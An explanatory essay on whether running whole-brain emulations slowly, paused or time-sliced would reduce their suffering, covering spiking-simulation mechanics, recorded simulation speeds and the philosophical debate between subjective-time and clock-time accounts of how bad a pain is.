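# Slowing, Pausing and Time-Slicing Brain Emulations to Reduce Suffering

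## What it means to slow, pause or time-slice a brain emulation

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that copies the causal structure of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has built one of a human or any other mammal. The idea has drawn ethical attention because a model that reproduces the workings of a brain might also reproduce its capacity for pain. If it does, the computer's operators will be able to control that pain in a way no doctor or farmer ever has, because they decide how fast the emulation runs. They can run it at a tenth of biological speed, stop it for a year and then continue, run it in short bursts, or let several emulations take turns on one machine. Whether any of these would reduce suffering depends partly on how a computer runs an emulation.

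### What an emulation is and why it might suffer

"Emulation" has a narrower meaning than "simulation". A simulation reproduces its target's outputs by whatever means work, whereas an emulation reproduces them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. *Whole brain emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) made this distinction, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still uses it. The 2025 report gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can write in the diarist's style, but if a friend asks it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would find the memory trace, or report that there was none.

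The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* uses the example of the Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer. Hobbyists emulate it with programs that reproduce its instruction set and timing well enough to run the original software unchanged. The timing of the old machine's parts has to be right only relative to one another. A modern computer can therefore run the emulation at half the original speed, and a game given the same key presses at the same points will go through exactly the same moves, only more slowly. The same holds for a brain emulation, and everything an operator can do with its speed depends on this.

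Nobody yet knows how much biological detail an emulation needs, including whether it must model glial cells, hormones or individual proteins. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on seven scales of internal detail, including the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons present and the ability of synapses (the connections between neurons) to change with experience. They call a model "whole brain" only if it has at least 90 per cent of the neurons.

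Human pain depends on brain activity, and functionalists hold that only the organisation of that activity matters: which neurons drive which others, how strongly and in what order. If they are right, an emulation that implements the same organisation has everything pain requires, and so could suffer. Opponents hold that pain needs living tissue, or some physical property of neurons that software lacks. They point out that even a perfect computer model of a stomach doesn't digest food.

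In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) say that a system merits moral consideration if, on the evidence we have, there is a non-negligible probability that it has interests of its own. They illustrate this with a fictional emulation named Emma, whom a company assembles around 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Her first state is an average of many brains and is barely coherent. She reaches something like dreaming or psychosis only after the computational equivalent of several million years of biological processing, and she needs another million or so before she thinks clearly. In the story, the science of consciousness has come to favour the view that a perfect emulation would feel what its biological counterpart feels. Even without that fictional finding, the low threshold of "non-negligible probability" is enough to make the treatment of emulations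 a serious question before anyone has proved or refuted functionalism.

### One run, step by step

Most large brain models use a very simple artificial neuron called the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron. Incoming signals push its voltage up, and the voltage leaks back towards rest. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and starts again. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of a fruit fly's brain made of about 140,000 of these neurons. For each neuron, the computer stores two changing numbers, the voltage *v* and the incoming drive *g*, both in millivolts, and a timer that keeps the neuron silent for 2.2 milliseconds after a spike. It also stores the strength of every connection.

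An update moves all of this forward by a small fixed amount of the brain's own time. In the conventional version of the fly model, which Wang and colleagues used as a reference for their chips, the amount is 0.1 milliseconds. The voltage settles with a time constant of 20 milliseconds and the drive fades with one of 5 milliseconds, so the rule for a neuron that is free to respond is:

new *v* = *v* + (0.1 / 20) × (*g* − *v*)

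new *g* = *g* − (0.1 / 5) × *g*

If a neuron has a voltage of 5 millivolts and a drive of 9, one update changes them to 5.02 and 8.82. The computer overwrites the old values with these, and the next update starts from them. If the voltage passes 7 millivolts, the neuron fires, both values drop to zero, and the spike reaches its target neurons 1.8 milliseconds, or eighteen updates, later. The state of the brain at any instant therefore includes spikes that have left one neuron but not yet reached another.

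On a machine with thousands of processor cores, the neurons are divided among the cores, and spikes have to travel between them. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the full cycle for a model of one square millimetre of cortex, with 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. Each core first updates its own neurons and records which ones fired. The cores then collect the identities of the firing neurons into compact lists and send the lists to the cores that hold the receiving synapses. Those cores look up each synapse's strength and delay and add the strength to a buffer, in the slot for the moment the signal is due. The next update reads that slot and clears it.

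One simulated second takes 10,000 such cycles. No core may start the next cycle until the others have finished, so every cycle lasts as long as its slowest part, and even at full speed many cores spend some of each cycle waiting. A brain emulation on a digital computer therefore has tiny halts even in ordinary operation, and an operator who slows the run makes them longer or more frequent.

The "0.1" in the rule above is an amount of brain time, and no term in the equations represents the time the computer takes to evaluate them. An update turns 5 into 5.02 whether it takes four microseconds or four hours, and a long sequence of updates produces the same spikes in the same order at either speed. This is the technical basis for the claim that an emulation could not tell from the inside how fast it was running.

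This claim holds only if the brain's inputs slow down with it. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), from the company Eon Systems, describes a fly-brain model that steers a virtual body. The software computes the brain's response to what the body senses, moves the body through 15 milliseconds of virtual physics, and repeats. Running the program more slowly slows the brain and its world together. If engineers instead connected an emulation to a live camera or a telephone line, slowing the brain would make the outside world appear to speed up, and the brain's updates would differ from those it would have gone through at its original speed.

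### Simulated time, wall-clock time and the speed factor

Two measures of time follow from this. *Simulated time* is the time that the modelled activity would have taken in a living brain: 10,000 updates of 0.1 milliseconds make one simulated second, whatever else happens. *Wall-clock time* is what an ordinary clock beside the computer shows. The *speed factor*, *s*, is the number of simulated seconds that the machine produces per wall-clock second:

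*s* = simulated time / wall-clock time

At *s* = 1, the emulation keeps pace with a living brain. At *s* = 0.01, one simulated minute takes 100 minutes of wall-clock time. During a pause, *s* is zero. Engineers usually quote the inverse. In *Constructive community race*, a review of a decade of work on the same cortical circuit, Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025) define a "real-time factor" as wall-clock time divided by model time, so a larger number means a slower run.

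For a living person, the two kinds of time never differ enough to matter, so people can ordinarily talk about how long a pain lasts without choosing between them. They can differ by a factor of thousands for an emulation, and philosophers disagree about which of them counts. An emulation can also run faster than a biological brain. Emma's millions of years of biological processing cannot fit into a company's development schedule at *s* = 1, so the story requires enormous speed, many copies working in parallel, or both.

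### Where an operator can step in

The most direct way to slow a run is to slow the processor. A chip performs its operations in time with an internal clock, so halving the clock rate doubles the time they take. Schöfmann and colleagues ran their cortical circuit 22.7 times faster than real time on chips with a 1.85-gigahertz clock. Each update took about 4.4 microseconds, or some 8,000 clock ticks. Halving the clock rate would reduce *s* from 22.7 to about 11. Reaching *s* = 0.01 this way would require cutting the clock rate more than two-thousandfold, to below one megahertz, which is far outside the range such chips are designed for.

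Idle waits have no such limit. The program finishes an update, does nothing for a set time and then starts the next. At *s* = 0.01, each update simulates 0.1 milliseconds but has to take 10 milliseconds of real time, so the chips in this example would compute for 4.4 microseconds and wait for the remaining 9,995.6 microseconds. Over any period longer than a few hundredths of a second, the result looks like a slow processor. Over shorter periods the two differ, because the slow processor spreads its work across the whole 10 milliseconds while the waiting one does it all in 4.4 microseconds. Whether the emulation experiences anything during the wait is a separate dispute.

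Saving and halting takes the wait to its extreme. The operator copies the whole state to storage, and the machine can then do other work or lose power without harm to the copy. To continue exactly where the run left off, the saved state has to include everything that the next update will read:

- the voltage, drive and timer of every neuron;
- the spikes still on their way;
- the strength of every synapse, if the brain can learn;
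- the position of the random-number generator, if the model uses random input;
- the state of the virtual body and its surroundings, if there are any.

If the operator leaves out the random numbers, the emulation still resumes, but its activity differs from what it would otherwise have been. This happens on a small scale in Wang and colleagues' fly model, which receives random input and produces slightly different spike times on every run.

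Sandberg and Bostrom already discussed such saved states, as backup copies, in 2008. The files would be large. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron for a mouse, or one to two terabytes for the whole brain. For a human brain, Wang and colleagues estimate about a petabyte (a thousand terabytes) for the synaptic strengths alone. Some current simulations avoid most of this storage. The program described in *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) runs a model with as many neurons as a human brain without storing a list of its synapses. It generates them from a formula each time a neuron fires, which works only because the model's synapses never change. An emulation that learned from experience would change its synapses all the time, so its operators would have to store every one.

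An operator can time-slice emulations by saving one and loading another so that they take turns. Computers have shared their processors among ordinary programs in this way since the 1960s. An emulation's average speed factor is its speed during a burst multiplied by its share of wall-clock time, so one that runs at the pace of life for one second in every ten has an average *s* of 0.1. On the machine of Schöfmann and colleagues, 22 copies of the cortical circuit could in principle take turns and each advance at roughly the pace of life, if switching took no time. But the machine's four chips are the fewest that can hold the circuit, so 21 of the copies would have to sit in slower memory elsewhere, and the machine would lose time at every switch. Longer turns mean fewer switches, so an operator who cares mainly about efficiency will tend to prefer them.

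Idle waits and time-slicing can give an emulation the same average speed but produce quite different total amounts of simulated life. With idle waits at *s* = 0.01, the machine produces 36 simulated seconds in an hour. If a hundred emulations take turns instead, each may also advance by only 36 simulated seconds in the hour, but the machine produces a hundred times as much simulated life. Whether "slowing" reduces suffering therefore depends on what the computer does with the time it saves.

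A reset uses the same equipment as a pause. The operator replaces the current state with an earlier saved one, and the emulation continues from there with no trace of what it went through in between, although the machine did carry out those updates. All the other interventions preserve the sequence of updates and change only when they run.

Some brain models run continuously instead of in steps. On the BrainScaleS-2 chip, electronic circuits behave like neurons. A capacitor charges and leaks as a cell membrane does, and no program computes the next voltage from the last. *Amortized Inference of Neuron Parameters on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) describes the chip, which has 512 neuron circuits and an adjustable speed that the experimenters set to 1,000 times that of biology. The speed depends on physical quantities such as capacitance and conductance. An operator can't insert a wait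 between updates because there are no separate updates, and saving the state would require measuring voltages that keep changing during the measurement. An emulation on analog hardware might therefore be easy to speed up or slow down within limits but hard to pause.

### How fast brain simulations have run

The cortical circuit from the previous examples offers the clearest record of simulation speeds, since many groups have run the same model on different machines. When the model appeared in 2014, one second of biological time took several minutes to compute. Senk and colleagues trace the progress since then. In 2018 SpiNNaker, a computer that engineers in Manchester built for brain models, ran the circuit 20 times slower than real time, and a year later it ran the circuit in real time. The purpose-built system neuroAIx reached 20 times faster than real time in 2023, and Schöfmann and colleagues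 raised the top speed to 22.7 times in 2026.

Adding hardware does not always increase speed. When Schöfmann and colleagues went from four chips to eight, their top speed fell to 15.6 times real time. The calculations for each neuron are trivial, and most of the time is spent sending spikes to the right place.

Larger and more detailed models run far slower. In 2021 Yamazaki and colleagues simulated resting activity in a model of the human cerebellum, the structure at the back of the brain that holds most of its neurons. The model had about 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion connections, and it ran 600 times slower than real time, according to Bradley and Saad's survey. In November 2025 a Japanese and American team presented a simulation of a mouse's whole cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with 158,976 nodes (University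 of Electro-Communications, 2025). The model represents each neuron as a branching tree of hundreds of interacting compartments, whereas the fly model describes each neuron with two numbers. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle told GeekWire that one second of brain activity took no more than 32 seconds to compute. He called that impressive for a model of this size, and said that very detailed simulations, even much smaller ones, often run thousands of times slower than real time.

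Two recent projects have simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in an entire human brain. The Digital Brain of 2024 simulated 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. CerebroSim, by Feng and colleagues, simulated 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The core phase of the CerebroSim runs took about 48 minutes of computation. Feng and colleagues judge their program by its throughput and by how well it scales to more nodes, and neither measure gives a speed factor.

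| Run | Neurons | Speed factor *s* | Wall-clock time for one simulated day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-scale cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion | 0.0017 | 600 days | Bradley and Saad |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 0.03 | 32 days | GeekWire |
| Cortical circuit on SpiNNaker, 2018 | 77,000 | 0.05 | 20 days | Senk and colleagues |
| Cortical circuit on SpiNNaker, 2019 | 77,000 | 1 | 1 day | Senk and colleagues |
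| Cortical circuit on neuroAIx, 2023 | 77,000 | 20 | 72 minutes | Senk and colleagues |
| Cortical circuit on Graphcore chips, 2026 | 77,000 | 22.7 | 63 minutes | Schöfmann and colleagues |
| BrainScaleS-2 chip, 2026 | up to 512 | 1,000 | 86 seconds | *Amortized Inference of Neuron Parameters on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* |

The last column is calculated from the speeds; nobody ran these models for a full simulated day at each speed. A machine's speed can also vary with what the brain is doing. Wang and colleagues ran their fly brain on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, which compute mainly when a neuron fires. They found it orders of magnitude faster than conventional simulation, with a larger advantage when the network was less active. On hardware like this, a burst of activity might take more wall-clock time per simulated second than a calm period. If pain involves such bursts, a single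 average value of *s* would understate how much wall-clock time they take.

None of these systems is an emulation in the strict sense. The simulated mouse cortex lacks plasticity (the brain's ability to rewire itself), the chemical signals that modulate whole circuits, and detailed sensory input. CerebroSim distributes its neurons according to grey matter volume in brain scans and connects them at random, in proportions the scans suggest, so it does not reproduce any particular person's cell-level wiring.

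The Eon fly is popularly seen as the closest thing to a brain emulation, since the company announced in March 2026 that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its brain model follows the mapped wiring of a real fly, and the virtual insect walks to food, grooms and eats. But Eon Systems acknowledges that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. It also says that a handful of output neurons stand in for more than a thousand, that separate controllers trained to imitate real flies produce the leg movements, and that the visual system's activity is somewhat "decorative".

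Critics questioned the controllers. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her team connected a nematode worm's wiring to a virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk. If a worm's brain can make a fly's body walk, then walking is poor evidence that a fly's brain is controlling the body. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, accepted that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly". The Carboncopies Foundation would instead check whether the neurons fire in the patterns and rhythms of a living fly, during tasks and between them. That is the better test when the question is suffering, because a body with built-in reflexes can look distressed or contented whatever the brain model is doing. A human emulation is further off; the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human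 brain simulation* puts it a few decades away.

The slow runs in this record are slow because running them faster is technically difficult. SpiNNaker's twentyfold slowdown in 2018 arose because of how its engineers had distributed neurons across a machine designed for one-millisecond steps, when the circuit needed steps a tenth as long. They redistributed the work and the slowdown disappeared. For models of whole mammalian brains, the main obstacles are memory and the links between processors. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that a single top-end graphics processor could do the arithmetic for a mouse brain of simple neurons in real time, but it has 288 gigabytes of memory and the model needs one to two terabytes. The teams give only technical reasons for their speeds, and none cites concern for what a model might feel.

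Schöfmann and colleagues report, however, that modellers want simulations to run a hundred times faster than real time, so that researchers can watch in minutes the learning that takes hours and days. Commercial owners would also have reasons to run emulations fast, as Bradley and Saad expect emulations to be easy to copy and a source of cheap labour. As hardware improves, cost will no longer force simulations to run slowly, and an emulation will run slowly only if someone decides that it should and accepts the lost output.

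## Why slowing may leave the amount of suffering unchanged

On the subjective-time view, slowing an emulation does not by itself reduce its suffering. A long pain is worse than a short one, on this view, because more time passes for the mind that has it, and for an emulation that time is simulated time. At a tenth of the speed, the emulated brain takes ten times as long by the clock, but it goes through the same activity in the same order, and so through the same pain.

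### Fast minds and slow minds

The philosopher Bostrom and the AI theorist Yudkowsky give a much-cited statement of the view in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. They imagine an emulation (which they call an "upload") that runs a thousand times faster than the original brain and watches the physical world through a video camera. In the time it takes a dropped coffee mug to fall, the upload finishes reading the morning newspaper and sends a few emails. One second of clock time gives it a thousand seconds of subjective time, or about 17 minutes.

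The difference in speed exists without the camera, which only lets the upload notice it. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen points out that a mind perceiving the world in its normal way will either have no impression of how fast time passes or find that it passes neither quickly nor slowly. The same is true at every speed for an emulation whose virtual surroundings slow down along with its brain.

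Bostrom and Yudkowsky distinguish the rate of subjective time from a distorted sense of time. A person may believe that it is one o'clock when it is a quarter past two, or take a stimulant that makes an hour seem longer than it was. They argue that even in a brain on cocaine, the basic computations probably run at about their usual speed. The drug makes the brain switch between thoughts more quickly. The speed factor, by contrast, changes the pace of every process in the emulated brain, including those it uses to judge time.

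Mistaken beliefs about duration don't support the subjective-time view, and its defenders don't rely on them. Mogensen describes someone who is in pain for six minutes but always believes, before, during and afterwards, that it lasts no more than five. The mistake doesn't make her any better off. Longer pain can also be worse for a subject who cannot compare durations. In a working-paper version of the article, Mogensen (2023) imagines a mind that remembers nothing from even a second ago. Two minutes of pain cannot seem longer to it than one, but two minutes are surely worse. Defenders of the subjective-time view can agree, because the total added up from short stretches of experience is twice as large after two minutes as after one, even if the subject cannot keep track of it.

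Bostrom and Yudkowsky raise two practical questions, one about punishment and one about rescue. The first is whether an upload sentenced to four years in prison should serve four years of clock time or of its own time. For an upload at *s* = 1,000, four clock years would feel like four millennia, while four years of its own time would be over in a day and a half. For a convict slowed to *s* = 0.1, four clock years would feel like less than five months. The answer may depend on the purpose of the sentence, since clock time matters for keeping a dangerous person away from the public, but the convict's own time seems more relevant if the point is hardship. The second question is whether it is more urgent to relieve a fast AI than a human when both are in pain, because the AI experiences more pain during each second of delay. If so, a human should be helped before a slowed emulation, because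 at *s* = 0.1 the emulation experiences six seconds of pain during a minute's delay, while the human experiences sixty.

Familiar ethical norms don't settle such cases, because the rate of subjective time hardly varies among biological humans. Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose a "Principle of Subjective Rate of Time", which holds that where the duration of an experience matters morally at a basic level, its subjective duration is what counts. They acknowledge that they are stating this principle without arguing for it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) rely on the same intuition in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. If a digital mind lives thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, they write, subjective time seems the correct measure of how much well-being it gains from living longer. They are discussing good lives, but the measure applies equally to bad ones. A miserable emulation at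 *s* = 0.001 would get through less than nine subjective hours of its misery in a calendar year.

### Ten minutes of pain at three speeds

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) propose, "very tentatively", that the duration of a digital mind's experience is wall-clock time multiplied by speed of computation. This is true by the definition of the speed factor. The substantive claim is their further proposition that running the same computation in half the time generates the same experience, in both quantity and quality. They count a second run of the same program as additional experience, so the claim applies to changes of speed but not to repetition.

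Suppose that an emulation is in steady pain for ten simulated minutes, and that each simulated minute adds five units of suffering (the unit is arbitrary). If each update advances the simulation by 0.1 milliseconds, the ten minutes take six million updates.

| Speed factor *s* | Wall-clock time | Total suffering | Suffering per wall-clock minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 minute | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 10 minutes | 50 | 5 |
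| 0.1 | 100 minutes | 50 | 0.5 |

The last run takes a hundred times as long as the first in clock time, but on the subjective-time view all three are equally bad.

The result doesn't depend on a steady pain or a steady machine. Write *i* for the intensity of the pain at a given moment, τ for simulated time and *t* for wall-clock time. A short stretch d*t* on the clock contains *s* d*t* of simulated time, so

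total suffering = ∫ *i* dτ = ∫ *i* *s* d*t*

If the machine drops to half speed for a while, each second of clock time adds half as much suffering, but the same brain activity takes twice as many seconds, so the total stays the same. Hardware that slows down during bursts of activity would take longer to run the worst moments of a pain, but it wouldn't add to the suffering.

### Lives that feel the same at any speed

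The arithmetic assumes that experience slows down with the processing. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a bioethics thesis that its author shared on the EA Forum (a discussion site for effective altruists), argues that it would be absurd for experience to continue at its old pace. Suppose a ten-minute conversation is repeated after all of one person's mental processes, including speech and hearing, have slowed tenfold, so that it now takes a hundred minutes. If her experience kept its old pace, it would end after ten minutes, and she would hear the last words ninety minutes before anyone spoke them. Avoiding this absurdity requires only a modest form of functionalism, on which a conscious reaction to a remark accompanies the brain's reaction to it.

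The argument shows that simulated time and clock time can differ, but not which of them makes a pain worse. Most people try to settle that with a thought experiment, which Mogensen sets out in detail although he rejects its conclusion. Nanoprobes spread through Simone's nervous system at her birth and record all her neural activity, down to the molecular level, until she dies. Engineers then use the recordings to simulate her whole life several times, each at a different clock speed. If a computer can support consciousness and the recordings are good enough, each simulation creates a new person who has exactly the experiences Simone had. One run takes decades and another takes less than an hour, which means a speed factor of more than 700,000 if Simone lived to 80.

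Many people find it natural to say that all these lives are equally good or bad, at least in how they feel. Every joy and toothache occurs in each run, and none of the copies could tell from the inside which run was hers. But the toothaches take up vastly different amounts of clock time. If the lives are nonetheless equal, a toothache isn't worse for lasting longer in clock time, and the best explanation is that it is worse for lasting longer in subjective time. Mogensen accepts that this would follow, but denies that we have good reason to think the lives are equal.

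Vacchablogga's 2020 blog post *Experiencing time, and pain* reduces the case for equality to a single principle, that experiences which feel exactly the same have the same intrinsic value. The post applies this principle to people for whom time merely seems to drag. This use is riskier because a dragging hour involves different brain activity from an ordinary one, and people may disagree about whether the two hours feel alike. The principle fits Simone's copies better because they go through identical activity.

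The same post considers the argument that a longer pain is worse because it contains more pain, since ten minutes of pain can be described as ten one-minute pains and five minutes as only five. Vacchablogga replies that more pain is worse only when all else is equal, and here the rate of subjective time differs. For an emulation, whether the slow run contains more pain depends on the unit used to count it. If the unit is a clock minute, a run slowed a hundredfold contains a hundred pains for every one in the fast run, but if the unit is a block of a thousand updates, both runs contain the same number.

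*The Subject in Subjective Time* tests the intuition with a first-person thought experiment based on the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. Someone lifts a headset off you, and you learn that everything you remember of your life took place in an arcade game that lasted a few minutes. The thesis compares three such games of equal clock length. In the first, your brain runs fast and you live through decades. In the second, you play for a few ordinary minutes with the same average level of pleasure and pain. In the third, you also play for a few ordinary minutes, but with false memories of decades. The first game seems to matter far more than the other two.

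The thesis acknowledges a gap in this argument. At the moment of waking, the person who lived the decades and the person with false memories are in the same state, and no single instant of the fast life feels any better or worse for being part of a fast life. The thesis finds no wholly satisfying principle to explain why the fast life should count for more, but it retains the intuition that it does, especially for suffering. Nobody, it argues, would swap one second of agony for half a second into which a faster brain had squeezed a million years of it. People who don't share this strong conviction will want a reason, and the most likely place to find one is in what the computer does.

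### Twenty steps at any pace

In *Sentience and clock speed*, the essayist Brian Tomasik (2011) opened an online discussion of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's questions. Pablo Stafforini suggested there in 2012 that, for a utilitarian who cares about pleasure and pain, only the computation matters, not how quickly a machine runs it. He wrote that changing the speed would change only the "density of experience", not the quantity of pain. Tomasik agreed, arguing that if an algorithm for happiness takes 20 steps, running them matters equally at any speed. In his view, time matters only because it limits what a brain can get done.

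One can write the claim as a sum. Let *b*₁ be what the first step contributes to the badness of an experience, *b*₂ what the second contributes, and so on:

total = *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*₂₀

This sum has no term for how long a step takes. On the clock-time view, each step would be multiplied by the number of seconds the machine spends on it, so running at a tenth of the speed would make each multiplier ten times larger. The disagreement about slowing is about whether the sum should include these multipliers.

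The theory of computation offers some support for leaving them out. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, passes through a sequence of configurations, and the model has no quantity for how long it stays in any of them. If a mind is essentially a computation of this kind, the pace of a run should make no difference to the mind. (Mogensen thinks the model simply leaves out something real.)

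The fact that a digital computer works in separate steps doesn't settle the matter either. Mogensen summarised his article in a forum post, *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, and a reader called Vasco objected that a digital mind's experience might be a sum of discrete states instead of a continuous flow. Mogensen replied that a discrete state can still occupy more or less time. A slower processor could make each state last longer, and their sum might then be larger. To block this reply, defenders of the subjective-time view need Stafforini's idea of density, which implies that when a step takes ten times as long, each second of it contains a tenth as much experience. Their opponents have to hold that each second of the slowed step contains as much pain as before. Both are claims about how experience relates to physical processes, and no experiment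 on a living brain has tested them, because nobody can slow a whole brain evenly.

### The comparison with intensity

In a 2020 report for Rethink Priorities, Jason Schukraft argued for the view by comparing duration with intensity. He was asking whether honeybees or songbirds, which may fit more experience into each second than humans do, suffer more in a given time. Two animals may feel different amounts of pain from electric shocks of the same strength, and people generally agree that what matters morally is how bad the shock feels, not its voltage. Schukraft suggested that we should judge duration by the subject's experience too. He concluded that the badness of a pain is its felt intensity multiplied by its felt duration.

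Mogensen discusses this argument in his forum post, using the example of a hand on a hot stove. We care about how intense the burn feels rather than how hot the stove is, and about how long the burning sensation lasts rather than how long the hand touches the stove. But this shows only that we should time the sensation instead of the contact, and we could still do that with an ordinary clock. A true counterpart to felt duration would be how intense a sensation seems, as opposed to how intense it is, and Mogensen doubts that this distinction makes sense.

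His answer rebuts the analogy. Suppose an emulation touches a virtual stove for two simulated seconds, and its hand hurts for ten simulated minutes. At *s* = 0.1, the contact lasts 20 seconds of clock time and the pain 100 minutes. Schukraft's comparison gives us a reason to ignore the contact and count the pain, but no reason to count the pain as ten minutes instead of a hundred.

Intensity may still support the subjective-time view in another way. If a neuron in the emulated brain fires 50 times per simulated second during the burn, then at *s* = 0.1 it fires five times per clock second. Someone who measures the pain's duration by the wall clock might be expected to measure its neural activity by the same clock, and on that clock the pain lasts ten times as long but the neuron fires at a tenth of the rate. This is Stafforini's density again, measured in spikes. An opponent can reasonably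 reply that felt intensity depends on how strongly neurons fire relative to one another, which slowing doesn't change. But the opponent is then measuring intensity from within the simulation and duration from outside it, and needs to explain why.

### Moving clocks

In the discussion that Tomasik started, a participant called DanielLC raised an argument from special relativity. Observers who move relative to one another disagree about how long an event takes, by a factor of 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *v* is their relative speed and *c* the speed of light. If a computer on a spacecraft passing the Earth at 80 per cent of the speed of light runs ten minutes of pain at *s* = 1, the pain lasts 16 minutes and 40 seconds as measured on Earth. DanielLC argued that if clock time determines how bad the pain is, the total suffering depends on the observer. Counting subjective time instead gives every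 observer the same total, because they all agree on how many updates the computer performed.

Mogensen, with help from the philosopher Hilary Greaves, answers that there is also a clock time in physics on which everyone agrees. The *proper time* of a pain is the time that an ideal clock would measure if it travelled with the sufferer. Observers on Earth and on the spacecraft can both calculate that it is ten minutes. A defender of the clock-time view can therefore use proper time without giving up any part of the view.

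Proper time, the time measured by a clock carried along with the sufferer, differs from subjective time. *The Subject in Subjective Time* draws this distinction even though it favours subjective time. Proper time applies equally to a stone, which has no experience of time. If an emulation's processor is slowed to a tenth of its speed, a clock beside the computer still measures the same proper time, but each hour contains only a tenth as much simulated time. Relativity gives no reason to prefer either measure. Schukraft, who also leans towards subjective time, likewise treats the physics as a separate issue, since travelling at close to the speed of light would not change how a creature experiences time.

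### Desires that outlast the run

Many philosophers think that a life can go well or badly in ways other than how it feels, such as whether desires are satisfied or frustrated. Because we want more than we can have, we need some way to weigh desires against each other, and one held for years may deserve more weight than a passing whim. In *Desire, time and ethical weight*, Bostrom (2006) argues that we should measure how long someone has had a desire in subjective time, and that a desire carries no weight for periods when the person is unconscious and has it only latently. On this measure, an emulation that has wanted its pain to stop for ten simulated minutes has a ten-minute-old desire at any speed, so running it slowly frustrates that desire no more than running it fast.

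But some desires concern the world outside the computer. A commenter on *The Subject in Subjective Time* objected that he cares about both kinds of time, because he cares about the state of the world as well as his own, and it would be bad to miss the time in which he could have changed it. Suppose an emulated mother wants to watch her biological daughter grow up, and her operator runs her at *s* = 0.01. The eighteen years of her daughter's childhood pass in about nine weeks of the mother's time. On the subjective-time view, her pains are no worse than at full speed, but she has lost something that mattered greatly to her. Slowing could also serve a desire of this kind, since an emulation that hopes to see a distant scientific discovery would experience less time while waiting for it.

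The objection limits what follows from the claim about pain without disputing the claim itself. An emulation could suffer equally at two speeds but have different welfare, so an operator who wants to know whether slowing would harm it has to consider what it cares about. If the emulation learns what it has missed and grieves, that grief is new brain activity, so the slowed run is no longer the same computation as the fast one.

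### Less per hour, the same per experiment

A laboratory might use an emulation to test painkillers in 50 trials, each with ten simulated minutes of pain. The series would take 8 hours and 20 minutes at *s* = 1 and about three and a half days at *s* = 0.1. On the subjective-time view, an hour of testing at *s* = 0.1 contains a tenth as much suffering as an hour at *s* = 1, but the emulation goes through 500 simulated minutes of pain over the full series at either speed.

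Slowing does reduce total suffering if the run ends at a set time. If a laboratory shuts an emulation down after 60 hours, the run produces 60 hours of simulated life at *s* = 1 but only six at *s* = 0.1. The slower run also produces only a tenth of the data. If the laboratory makes up the shortfall by running ten slow copies side by side, each in the same pain, the suffering per hour of real time returns to its full-speed level.

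## Why slowing may make suffering worse

If the clock-time view is right, a pain is worse the longer it lasts by the clock, so slowing an emulation that is in pain adds to its suffering. Few people find this plausible at first. Mogensen's *Welfare and Felt Duration* (*Noûs*, November 2025) makes the most thorough case for taking it seriously. Mogensen attacks the subjective-time view and gives no positive argument for the clock-time view, although he calls it "a lot more plausible than it might initially appear" in the working-paper version. He mainly had fast minds in mind, such as emulations on fast hardware and small animals with quick senses, but his reasoning applies equally to slow ones.

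### Ten minutes of pain by the wall clock

Take again the emulation in steady pain for ten simulated minutes. On the clock-time view, each wall-clock minute adds five units of suffering, so the total depends on the speed factor. With *i*, *t* and τ as before (intensity, wall-clock time and simulated time),

total suffering = ∫ *i* d*t* = ∫ (*i* / *s*) dτ

Dividing by *s* = 0.1 makes the total ten times larger. The table compares the two views, first for the ten-minute pain and then for an emulation that is in the same steady pain until its laboratory shuts it down after 60 hours of real time.

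| Run | Wall-clock time | Total on the subjective-time view | Total on the clock-time view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten simulated minutes, *s* = 10 | 1 minute | 50 | 5 |
| Ten simulated minutes, *s* = 1 | 10 minutes | 50 | 50 |
| Ten simulated minutes, *s* = 0.1 | 100 minutes | 50 | 500 |
| Shutdown after 60 hours, *s* = 1 | 60 hours | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Shutdown after 60 hours, *s* = 0.1 | 60 hours | 1,800 | 18,000 |

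On the clock-time view, slowing an emulation in constant pain never reduces its suffering. Slowing makes no difference if the run ends at a set hour, and it increases the suffering if the run ends when the work is finished. The 50 painkiller trials, which involve 500 simulated minutes of pain, would involve 5,000 minutes of pain by the clock at *s* = 0.1. An operator who held this view and could not avoid the trials should run them as fast as the hardware allows.

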